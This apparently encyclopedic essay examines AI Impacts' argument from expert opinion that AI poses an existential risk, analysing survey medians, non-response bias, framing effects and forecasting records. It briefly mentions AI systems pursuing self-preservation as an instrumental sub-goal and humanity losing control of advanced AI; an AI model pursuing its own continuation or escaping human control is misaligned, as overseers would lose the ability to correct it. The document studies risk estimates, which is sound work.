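# AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion that AI is an existential risk

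## The argument and its premises

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk. The argument from expert opinion appeals to the judgment of those best placed to assess the risk, who often give it a substantial probability, such as 5%. It is the last of ten entries in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a wiki page that Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in August 2024.

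AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, which Grace started with Paul Christiano in 2014. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The group also runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which asks authors at leading AI venues what they expect from AI, so it gathers much of the evidence for the argument it lists. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), the blog version of the list, cites the group's own 2023 survey in support.

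The other nine entries are about AI and its effects. In one, competent AI agents come to control the future and direct it towards goals at odds with human welfare. In another, events speed up until people no longer have time to make meaningful choices. The entry on expert opinion is about what certain people believe, and it does not describe how the catastrophe would come about.

### What the wiki states

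In slightly plainer words, the entry has two premises:

1. AI researchers, expert forecasters, specialists in AI risk, relevant social scientists and some others are better placed than anyone else to judge how large the existential risk from AI is.
2. In these groups, the median member often gives a substantial credence, for example 5%, to AI causing human extinction or a similar loss of power.

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. The median member of a group is the one whose answer is in the middle when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, so if the median is 5%, at least half the members answered 5% or more.

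The only counterargument AI Impacts lists is that most of these groups have never demonstrated skill at forecasting and that, as far as it knows, none has done so for speculative events more than five years ahead.

The wiki version of the second premise gives 5% as its example, while the blog version of 13 August 2024 gives a range of 0.4% to 5%. The range makes the blog's claim noticeably weaker, since people could reasonably disagree about whether 0.4% is "substantial". AI Impacts' change log for the wiki showed no edit to the list after 15 August 2024, so the wiki still gave 5% in May 2026.

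The entry is also the only one of the ten without a link to a main article. AI Impacts' *Sitemap* for the wiki lists separate pages for seven of the other arguments but none for expert opinion. The closest match is AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), which collects survey results but does not use them to make an argument.

AI Impacts was late to add expert opinion to its list of arguments. A draft that Grace last edited on 18 June 2024 left it out, and a line at the top noted the omission. A month later, AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* included the group's survey result under "General evidence", a heading for evidence that points to no specific scenario. By August, expert opinion had become the tenth argument. The July classification was arguably clearer, because a survey result can raise or lower confidence that something will go wrong but can't replace an explanation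 of what would go wrong.

### The premise the wiki leaves out

Both premises describe people. To reach any conclusion about AI, the argument needs a further premise: that these people's credences track the real risk, meaning that they would tend to be lower if the risk were lower and higher if it were higher. ("Real risk" can stand here for the probability that an ideally careful judge would give on the evidence now available.)

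Young came close to raising this point on the wiki on 15 August 2024. He uploaded a photograph of a machine learning conference to go with the entry, with the caption "What should our response be to the median view of these people?" About an hour later he restored the earlier version, which removed the photograph and its caption.

The listed counterargument, that researchers lack a forecasting record, makes sense only as an attack on the premise that their estimates track the risk. A researcher without a record may still be better placed than anyone else to judge the risk, and may still answer 5%, but the missing record is a reason to doubt that this answer is informative about the risk.

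"Best placed" is a comparison, so AI researchers could know more than anybody else about where AI is heading and still know very little about it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how laypeople should decide which experts to trust, argues that an expert must hold more true beliefs about a field than most people do, and must also hold a substantial body of them.

Some philosophers doubt the tracking premise for experts in general. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same biases. This is more plausible for people forecasting the effects of machines that do not exist yet than for an engineer inspecting a bridge, who has seen many bridges and learned which ones failed. So a general trust in science is not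 enough to support the tracking premise in the case of AI, where it needs its own evidence.

### Three possible conclusions

The wiki entry does not state a conclusion either. Its place on the list implies that AI poses an existential risk, but that could mean at least three things: that the risk cannot be dismissed, that it is about 5%, or that catastrophe is likely.

The claim that the risk cannot be dismissed needs the least support, and part of it does not need the tracking premise. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace points out that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She argues that, if true, this would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured. The survey answers show that it is false, even if every researcher's number is a poor forecast. Treating the danger as a real possibility requires a weak form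 of the tracking premise, namely that researchers would have been at least somewhat less likely to give such answers if the danger were negligible.

Concluding that the risk is about 5% requires much more. The experts would have to be well calibrated, so that events they give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. The median would have to be the right way to summarize a wide spread of answers. One would also have to choose which group to believe, because the two ends of the range in the blog version differ by a factor of more than twelve. Grace does not draw this conclusion. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks the better response is often urgent and more dedicated analysis, not action on the exact figures.

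The premises cannot support the claim that catastrophe is likely. If anything they count against it, since someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance thinks it probably won't happen. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog made a related complaint, that the whole list blurred "existential risk is possible" with "is likely". The commenter had often answered no with the stronger claim in mind, and noted that an argument built on 5% was clearly not meant to establish it. Most disputes the commenter had come across were about whether the risk is below 20% or above 50%. In such a dispute, a 5% median favours the less worried side, and someone who starts at 60% and defers to it would have to lower their estimate a lot.

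### How far a poll should move a reader

A reader can use probability theory to work out how much weight the second premise should carry for them. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from any survey.

Suppose a reader gives 10% to the hypothesis that the risk is substantial, and takes "substantial" to mean a chance of at least 1%. The reader then learns that the median expert says 5%. The effect depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

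$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{median of about 5\%} \mid \text{risk is substantial})}{P(\text{median of about 5\%} \mid \text{risk is not substantial})}$$

The reader multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. With a ratio of 2, the odds become 2 to 9 and the credence rises to 2/11, or about 18%. With a ratio of 1.1, the odds become 1.1 to 9 and the credence rises only to about 11%.

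The likelihood ratio depends on how differently the experts would have answered if the risk were substantial than if it were not, rather than on the 5% itself. If a median of about 5% had an 80% chance of occurring given a substantial risk and a 40% chance otherwise, the ratio is 2. If the two chances are 88% and 80%, it is 1.1. Much of the disagreement about the argument concerns how likely such a median would be without a substantial risk. Researchers might answer something like 5% when asked about any alarming and unfamiliar prospect. In that case, the poll results would be much the same whether or not the risk was substantial, and they should hardly change the reader's view.

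Grace's own view in 2018 suggests a fairly low ratio. *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that she thought experts' guesses about when AI would reach various milestones were only weak evidence. It would be odd to trust the same people more on extinction, where they have even less experience to draw on.

Thousands of researchers have answered the survey, but whether their number makes up for the weakness of each opinion as evidence depends on how they formed their views. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener has taken the guru's opinion into account, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only some of the time, as long as the agreement is equally probable whether the guru is right or wrong. In the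 running example, fifty experts who each supply a ratio of 1.1 would together raise the reader's probability from 10% to about 93% if their judgments were fully independent given the truth. If all fifty repeated one colleague's opinion, they would raise it to 11%.

Goldman thinks that scientists usually deserve a presumption of partial independence, because they criticise one another. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind the guru case does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, survey responses from thousands of people in one field do not amount to thousands of separate pieces of evidence, because those people share teachers, conferences and news.

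Readers who agree on how strong the poll is as evidence can still disagree about whether to worry, because they may start from different prior probabilities. One general counterargument on AI Impacts' July 2024 page is that human extinction is a rare event and so deserves a very low prior. A reader who starts at 0.1% and accepts a likelihood ratio of 2 for the poll ends at about 0.2%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

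Experts presumably worry about AI because of arguments, including some of the other nine on the list. A reader who has already weighed those nine and then adds the experts' opinion may be counting the same considerations twice. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* wrote that the experts were persuaded by arguments other than "experts think this".

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, works out the logic behind this objection. He pictures a causal chain. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe it. Somebody who sees only the last link, the experts' belief, can reason backwards to the existence of good arguments and from there to the truth of the claim. But somebody who knows the arguments fully is already standing at the middle link, and the experts' belief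 adds nothing:

$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{arguments}, \text{expert belief}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{arguments})$$

His everyday example is a sprinkler that runs only at night. Knowing that it is night makes a slippery sidewalk more likely, but not for someone who already knows whether the sprinkler is on.

The ratio for the reader in the example therefore shrinks as they read more of the arguments. Suppose the other nine arguments have already raised the reader's credence from 10% to 30%. Applying the full ratio of 2 would raise it to about 46%. If the 30% already reflects most of what the experts know, a ratio of 1.1 is more accurate and raises the credence to about 32%.

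The ratio seldom falls to 1, because the equation holds only for a reader who has the experts' full arguments and can judge them. Yudkowsky concedes that authority always keeps some weight. A good authority is more likely to have heard of any counterevidence, and judging the strength of a step in an argument may take intuitions that need decades to acquire. Both points apply to AI, where a newcomer may find an argument about machine goals persuasive without knowing what happens when engineers train a real system.

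The objection also assumes that the experts got their credences from the arguments, which many of the survey's respondents may not have done. In the FAQ, Grace reports that people who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most gave the same 5% median as the whole sample. Counting their answers as evidence can hardly double-count arguments they have barely encountered. But it is then unclear what their answers are based on, and the link between expert belief and the truth looks weaker for them.

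The best reply to the objection is that the argument is for people who are not well informed about the topic. Another LessWrong commenter saw it this way, but thought it was close to a fallacy for everyone else. As Goldman describes it, a layperson lacks some of the expert's premises, cannot easily tell how well they support the conclusion, and does not know which objections experts have already answered. The layperson can still have good reason to think that the expert has good reasons. Most voters and legislators are in this position with regard to AI, and they cannot wait until they have mastered the field to form a view. Grace argues that every policy on AI, including doing nothing, already relies on somebody's guess about the future. She thinks that the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is deciding.

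## What the surveyed groups answered

Surveys can test the second premise, which is about experts' credences. For AI researchers, the main evidence is ESPAI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results do not seem to be out yet. In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts described them as coming soon. More than a year later, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still relied on the 2023 survey for AI researchers' views. The newest published answers therefore date from October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

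### Who received the survey

AI Impacts chooses its experts by where they publish. Authors with a recent paper at one of the chosen venues could be invited, whether or not they had ever thought about catastrophe. In 2016 the venues were NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted responded, or 21%. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, because it was sharing the list of addresses with another survey, and 738 people responded, or 17%.

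For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to every author whose address it could find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18,459 of the 20,066 email addresses worked and that 2,778 people (15%) responded. A peer-reviewed version with the same title, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025 and also covers the 2022 survey.

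The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also offered people $50 to take the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes. It first tested the offer on one of two small pilot groups, and extended it to everyone after that group responded at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid one. The vague invitation and the payment were both meant to reduce selection bias, since an unpaid survey about extinction would probably attract mostly people with strong views on it.

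AI Impacts sent most questions to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. This is why one of the extinction questions had only 655 answers in 2023. Nearly all the other respondents answered a different version of that question.

### What the questions asked

Nearly everyone answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

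"Extremely bad" could include many outcomes less bad than extinction. To check what respondents had in mind, AI Impacts added two direct questions in 2022, as AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains, and a third in 2023. Each respondent saw at most one of them, near the end of the survey. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the deadline:

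- The general version names "future AI advances" as the cause.
- The control version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year version is the general one with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| "Extremely bad" effect of HLMI | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
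| General version | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| General version | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control version | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Control version | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year version | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median for "extremely bad" was also 5% in 2016. So for AI researchers who answered the survey, the second premise is correct, and it has been correct in every published round. (The control version describes only one of the routes to catastrophe that the general version covers, so its higher median is a sign that wording affects the answers.)

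### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

On the general version, the mean answer in 2023 was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. The mean is higher because some people answer 60% or 90%, while nobody can answer less than 0%. For example, five people answering 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce the same mean and median as the survey. If the most worried person answered 15% instead of 65%, the mean would fall to 6.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

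The real answers were about as spread out as in this invented example. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general version ran from 0% to 70%. This means at least one respondent in twenty put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, and at least one in twenty put it at 70% or more. There was no consensus around 5%, although the accurate statement "The median researcher says 5%" can easily suggest one.

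The median also doesn't show how many people gave higher numbers. On the general version, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. On the control version, 51% did, which was enough to put the median at 10%. A difference of four percentage points could double the median because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median jumps from one to the next.

Many respondents who expected AI to go well also thought it could end in disaster. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes of HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and that 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

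### Extinction or something like it

None of the direct questions is about extinction alone. A respondent who gives 0.1% to everyone dying and 5% to humanity permanently losing control of its future would answer about 5% to the general version. Another respondent might give the same answer while thinking only of extinction. Because these answers are indistinguishable, they don't support headlines about a 5% chance of extinction.

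Grace concedes this in the FAQ. AI Impacts chose the broader wording because it was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity, including ones with survivors. She adds that some evidence suggests literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers more often worry about things other than extinction. She also notes that the two words may bring different causes to mind, which makes it more misleading to shorten the phrase to "extinction".

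This only slightly weakens the argument on the wiki, because existential risk includes both kinds of outcome. It matters more to anyone who thinks one is much worse than the other. It also matters when comparing ESPAI with surveys that asked only about extinction.

### The people who did not answer

A more serious objection is non-response bias: the people who answer the survey may differ in opinion from those who don't. In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts reached did not answer. AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell has objected both to who answers the survey and to which venues it leaves out.

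The complaint about venues is partly right. All six venues publish mainly technical work, and researchers who study AI's effects on society are invited only if they also publish in one of them. Yet the wiki's first premise includes relevant social scientists among the people best placed to judge. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two. But the new venues are also technical, so we can't infer from this how people at an AI ethics conference would have answered.

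In the FAQ, Grace gives several replies to the concern about who answers the survey. One is that few people left once they saw the questions. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. She calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the people who left or skipped the extinction question were exactly the least worried ones. This reply is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished, though the medians for the two questions asked in both years did not change.

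In 2023, 2,778 people answered at least one question, and another 492 opened the survey but answered nothing. Grace thinks few of the 492 left because the survey mentioned extinction, since they could see at most three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third mentioned it.

Her best reply is that respondents with little interest in the subject, those who had hardly ever discussed smarter-than-human machines, gave the same 5% median as respondents overall. If worried researchers had been more likely to take the survey and had pushed up the result, the median should fall when they are excluded, but it does not. The median among those who had thought about the topic "a lot" or "a great deal" was 9%, but the overall figure does not depend on them.

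This is convincing against the suspicion that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5%, but less so against the opposite worry, that people who consider the exercise silly stayed away. An invitation to a survey on "the future of AI progress" does not mention extinction, but it makes clear that the survey involves speculation about the future. A researcher who thinks such speculation is worthless may delete the email, and might also have answered 0%. Respondents who had thought little about the topic were still willing to give the survey a quarter of an hour, so they may differ from people who had thought little about it and declined.

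There is little direct evidence on why people decline. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain their reasons, and only twelve out of tens of thousands did. Two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention going to long-term risks instead of "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers are far too few to estimate how common such motives are, but their answers show that some people decline because of their views.

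AI Impacts also compared the public profiles of 369 people who responded in 2023 with those of 589 who did not. Researchers in industry, women, highly cited authors and people in Asia were all less likely to respond. The low response from Asia may have lowered the survey's estimates, if anything, because respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment. Seniority made little difference on most measures. An extremely bad outcome was given at least a 5% chance by 58% of all respondents and 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations, but by only 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field, which puts that last group's median slightly below 5%.

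Comparisons like these can only detect bias linked to traits that appear on a public profile. Other bias could also affect the median. The 58% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5% were about 9% of everyone AI Impacts reached, because only 15% responded. For the median of the whole group to be at least 5%, at least half of the group must give a probability that high. The other 41 percentage points would have to come from the 85% who did not respond, so about 49% of them would have to give at least 5%.

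The median would therefore still be 5% if non-respondents were only a bit less worried than respondents. It would fall below 5% if 45% of non-respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% of respondents. A difference of that size between people who accept an invitation and people who ignore it would not be surprising. Nobody has measured the share among non-respondents. Grace suggests paying some of those invited much more than $50 to see whether the additional respondents answer differently.

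A response rate of 15% is not unusually low. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis that predicts about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a normal response rate only shows that other large surveys have the same problem. The median respondent gave 5%. The median for all the authors is probably not tiny, but it could well be lower (or higher) than 5%.

### Forecasters, risk specialists and others

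In 2019 another team, Zhang and colleagues, wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability these researchers gave for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2%. That is less than half the figure from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which drew on the same two conferences. The results are not strictly comparable, however. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that Zhang's team reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI.

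The wiki's first premise also mentions expert forecasters and specialists in AI risk. Both groups took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The forecasters were 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Their median was 0.38%, presumably the source of the 0.4% in the blog version of the argument. The median was 3% among the AI experts, 2% among the experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk in general.

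The expert groups were small, so some of these medians are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10% and overlaps with the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. The interval for the specialists in existential risk, 1.9% to 14%, does not overlap with the superforecasters' interval.

The highest estimate came from AI safety leaders, whose median in a February 2026 poll was 25%, about 65 times the superforecasters' figure. They have probably spent more time on the question than anyone else, but many of them presumably chose the work because they already thought the danger was large. Grace and colleagues raise the same difficulty about the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the subject. More thought should improve a person's judgment, but worry also makes people think more, so a high estimate from such a group is hard to interpret.

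Differences in the questions explain part of the spread. The tournament asked only about extinction, so a respondent who mainly fears disempowerment would give a much lower number there than in ESPAI. The deadline probably matters less, because adding a 100-year limit to the ESPAI question left the median at 5%, and the tournament's deadline was only about 20 years shorter.

But the wording cannot explain the gap between superforecasters and specialists inside the tournament, where everyone was forecasting the same event.

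These answers are consistent with the second premise, which is only that the median is "often" substantial. If 1% counts as substantial, every group here with a reported median meets that standard except the superforecasters. The answers fit less well with the first premise, which treats all these groups as the people best placed to judge, without ranking them. If the real chance of extinction by 2100 is near 0.4%, the specialists' median is far too high, and if it is near 5%, the superforecasters' median is far too low. At least one group on the wiki's list must therefore be badly wrong, so being on the list does not guarantee that a group's judgment is reliable.

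## Whether the answers are good evidence

If at least one of these groups is badly wrong, it helps to know which of them forecasts well. In the 2023 survey paper, Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and have no unusual forecasting skill as far as the team knows. Knowing a subject often improves forecasts less than one would expect. In the paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues cite a long-term study that found experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did.

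The 2016 paper also gives a reason for optimism about forecasting. Single breakthroughs are hard to predict, but long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, and so have some trends in AI performance. Researchers could use those trends to predict when AI will reach certain milestones. The same approach is little help in predicting extinction, because there is no past trend to extrapolate.

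People can also build AI systems without knowing the arguments about risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with machine learning experience. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Ignorance may explain some of their lack of concern, but people who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about it.

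### No record on extinction

Forecasters build a track record by giving probabilities for many events and comparing them with what happens. They can't do this for human extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be alive afterward to check the forecasts.

If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, that would be only weak evidence about which group forecast better. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave that outcome a 99.62% chance, and the median AI expert gave it 97%. The likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03, which barely favours the superforecasters.

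*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring. An organiser randomly divides accurate forecasters into two teams and asks each team to predict the other's median answer. The organiser can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100. If the teams can't coordinate, forecasters should do best by working out the most defensible answer and expecting other careful people to reach it too.

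The 2022 tournament used this method for its long-run questions. The method gives forecasters a reason to think hard, but they can also score well by sharing the other team's mistakes, so Karger and colleagues treat the scores as an imperfect proxy for accuracy.

### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents when AI could take a list of long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and "solve one without more input from humans". The aggregate forecast was a 50% chance by 2050.

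On 20 November 2026, about three years after the survey, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several such checks and confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

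The proof does not strictly meet the survey's condition, because a human contributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Still, 2050 now looks far too late, since it would mean AI needs roughly another 24 years to go from assisting with this proof to solving such a problem alone.

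One early success doesn't prove that the respondents were badly calibrated, since a forecast with its midpoint in 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026. Their forecasts haven't all been too late, either. The 2016 respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive, which is consistent with their forecast.

The 2022 tournament offers a broader test, because its organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to the four outcomes that concerned AI.

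| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

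Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts a similar result from an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. By the second year the experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

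The experts' 3% for extinction does not clearly deserve more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts may have given a higher figure simply because they expect more of technology in general. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50, so the experts were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate.

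The institute also found correlations close to zero between how accurate forecasters were on the resolved questions and how worried they were about long-term risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly moved either side towards the other.

### Why late forecasts do not show which way 5% is wrong

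If researchers underestimated how fast AI would improve, they may also have underestimated the danger, because faster progress leaves less time for precautions. But they may equally have underestimated how much AI will speed up safety research. The risk depends on whether people can control very capable systems and on how companies and governments respond, and a forecast of when AI will produce a mathematical proof is little evidence about either.

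The arrival date of advanced AI matters more when a forecast has a deadline, because earlier arrival means more years of exposure. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 when the organisers asked them to assume that AI with general human-level abilities, or with a similarly transformative effect, would arrive by 2070. Anyone who now thinks such AI will arrive much sooner than the superforecasters expected has a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate. The general version of the ESPAI question has no deadline, so this correction does not apply to the researchers' 5%.

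The researchers' answers show how loosely they connect AI progress with extinction risk. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The median answers to the two direct extinction questions in both surveys did not change. Perhaps the news was irrelevant to the eventual risk, or good and bad news cancelled out. But a judgment that tracks the risk should respond to evidence about it, and we would also expect a median to stay at 5% if that were just a natural answer to an alarming question.

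### How much the wording changes the answers

Even on timing, which is closer to their expertise, researchers give very different answers to similar questions. AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would arrive, and others when "full automation of labor" would arrive, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and on full automation of labor by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

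Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, could be automated, and thinking about concrete jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question was only about whether the machines could exist. These explanations make the gap less absurd, but several of them imply that minor features of a questionnaire can move a forecast by decades.

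The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer, even when the question was the same. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. It gave the other half fixed periods and asked for the probabilities. The aggregate answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed periods.

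The raw answers show the same thing without statistical modelling. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of only 30%, and the median reached 50% only when the question asked about 40 years. Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts averages the two, which is reasonable but does not resolve the disagreement.

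Adamczewski also combines the HLMI and full-automation answers and gets a median date of 2073. He finds that others have reported the HLMI date far more often than the later full-automation date, so even a careful reader may have seen only the earlier date.

### Percentages and tiny odds

The largest framing effect comes from a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament. College graduates first estimated the chance of extinction as a percentage. In a follow-up, the organisers gave them examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer in the form "1-in-X". The median for extinction from any cause by 2100 fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues also describe a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude for existential risk from AI.

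The organisers changed the examples and the answer format together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% would be worthless as an estimate.

Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ for doubting that they would. People who believe the chance is 0.0001%, but feel they should enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or much more, and it would be strange if all of those were confused attempts to express a tiny number. As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and she says it isn't clear which format produces more reliable answers.

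Her last reply is that people who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. They have presumably come across other improbable events, so if comparisons with such events drastically lowered people's estimates, theirs should be low.

The reply about whole numbers works well against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and rounded it up. It works less well if they had no number in mind, only a sense that catastrophe was unlikely but possible, and looked for a percentage to fit. The reply about people who have thought a lot is also weaker than it looks, since they may have thought about it because they were already worried. Quantitative training probably makes researchers less susceptible than the public to the format of the question, but a much smaller effect would still matter. A tenfold drop would turn 5% into 0.5%,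 close to the superforecasters' figure. AI Impacts could test for the effect by giving the "1-in-X" version to a random group of its respondents.

### A part that seems likelier than the whole

The extinction questions already contain one such experiment. The control version covers only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so its probability cannot be higher than that of the general version, which covers them all:

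$$P(\text{catastrophe through loss of control}) \leq P(\text{catastrophe through AI advances})$$

The medians were the wrong way round in both 2022 and 2023, with 10% for the part and 5% for the whole.

Each respondent saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should hold roughly the same opinions. The medians exaggerate the difference because answers cluster on round numbers, but the means for 2023 also differ, at 19.4% and 16.2%. This gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

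A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. Psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a similar mistake in 1983, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than the same story with fewer details. Some respondents may instead have taken "AI advances causing" to exclude cases in which human failure was the main cause. In either case, the answer depends on the question's wording as well as the respondent's opinion of the risk.

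The 5% figure is therefore not a precise measurement of what researchers believe. The question about loss of control should have produced the same number as the general question or a lower one, but it produced a number twice as high, so the survey can't distinguish a typical belief of 4% from one of 8%. This doesn't show that 5% is too high, because the answers could be made consistent either by lowering the figure for loss of control to 5% or by raising the general figure to 10%.

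### What the questions assume and leave out

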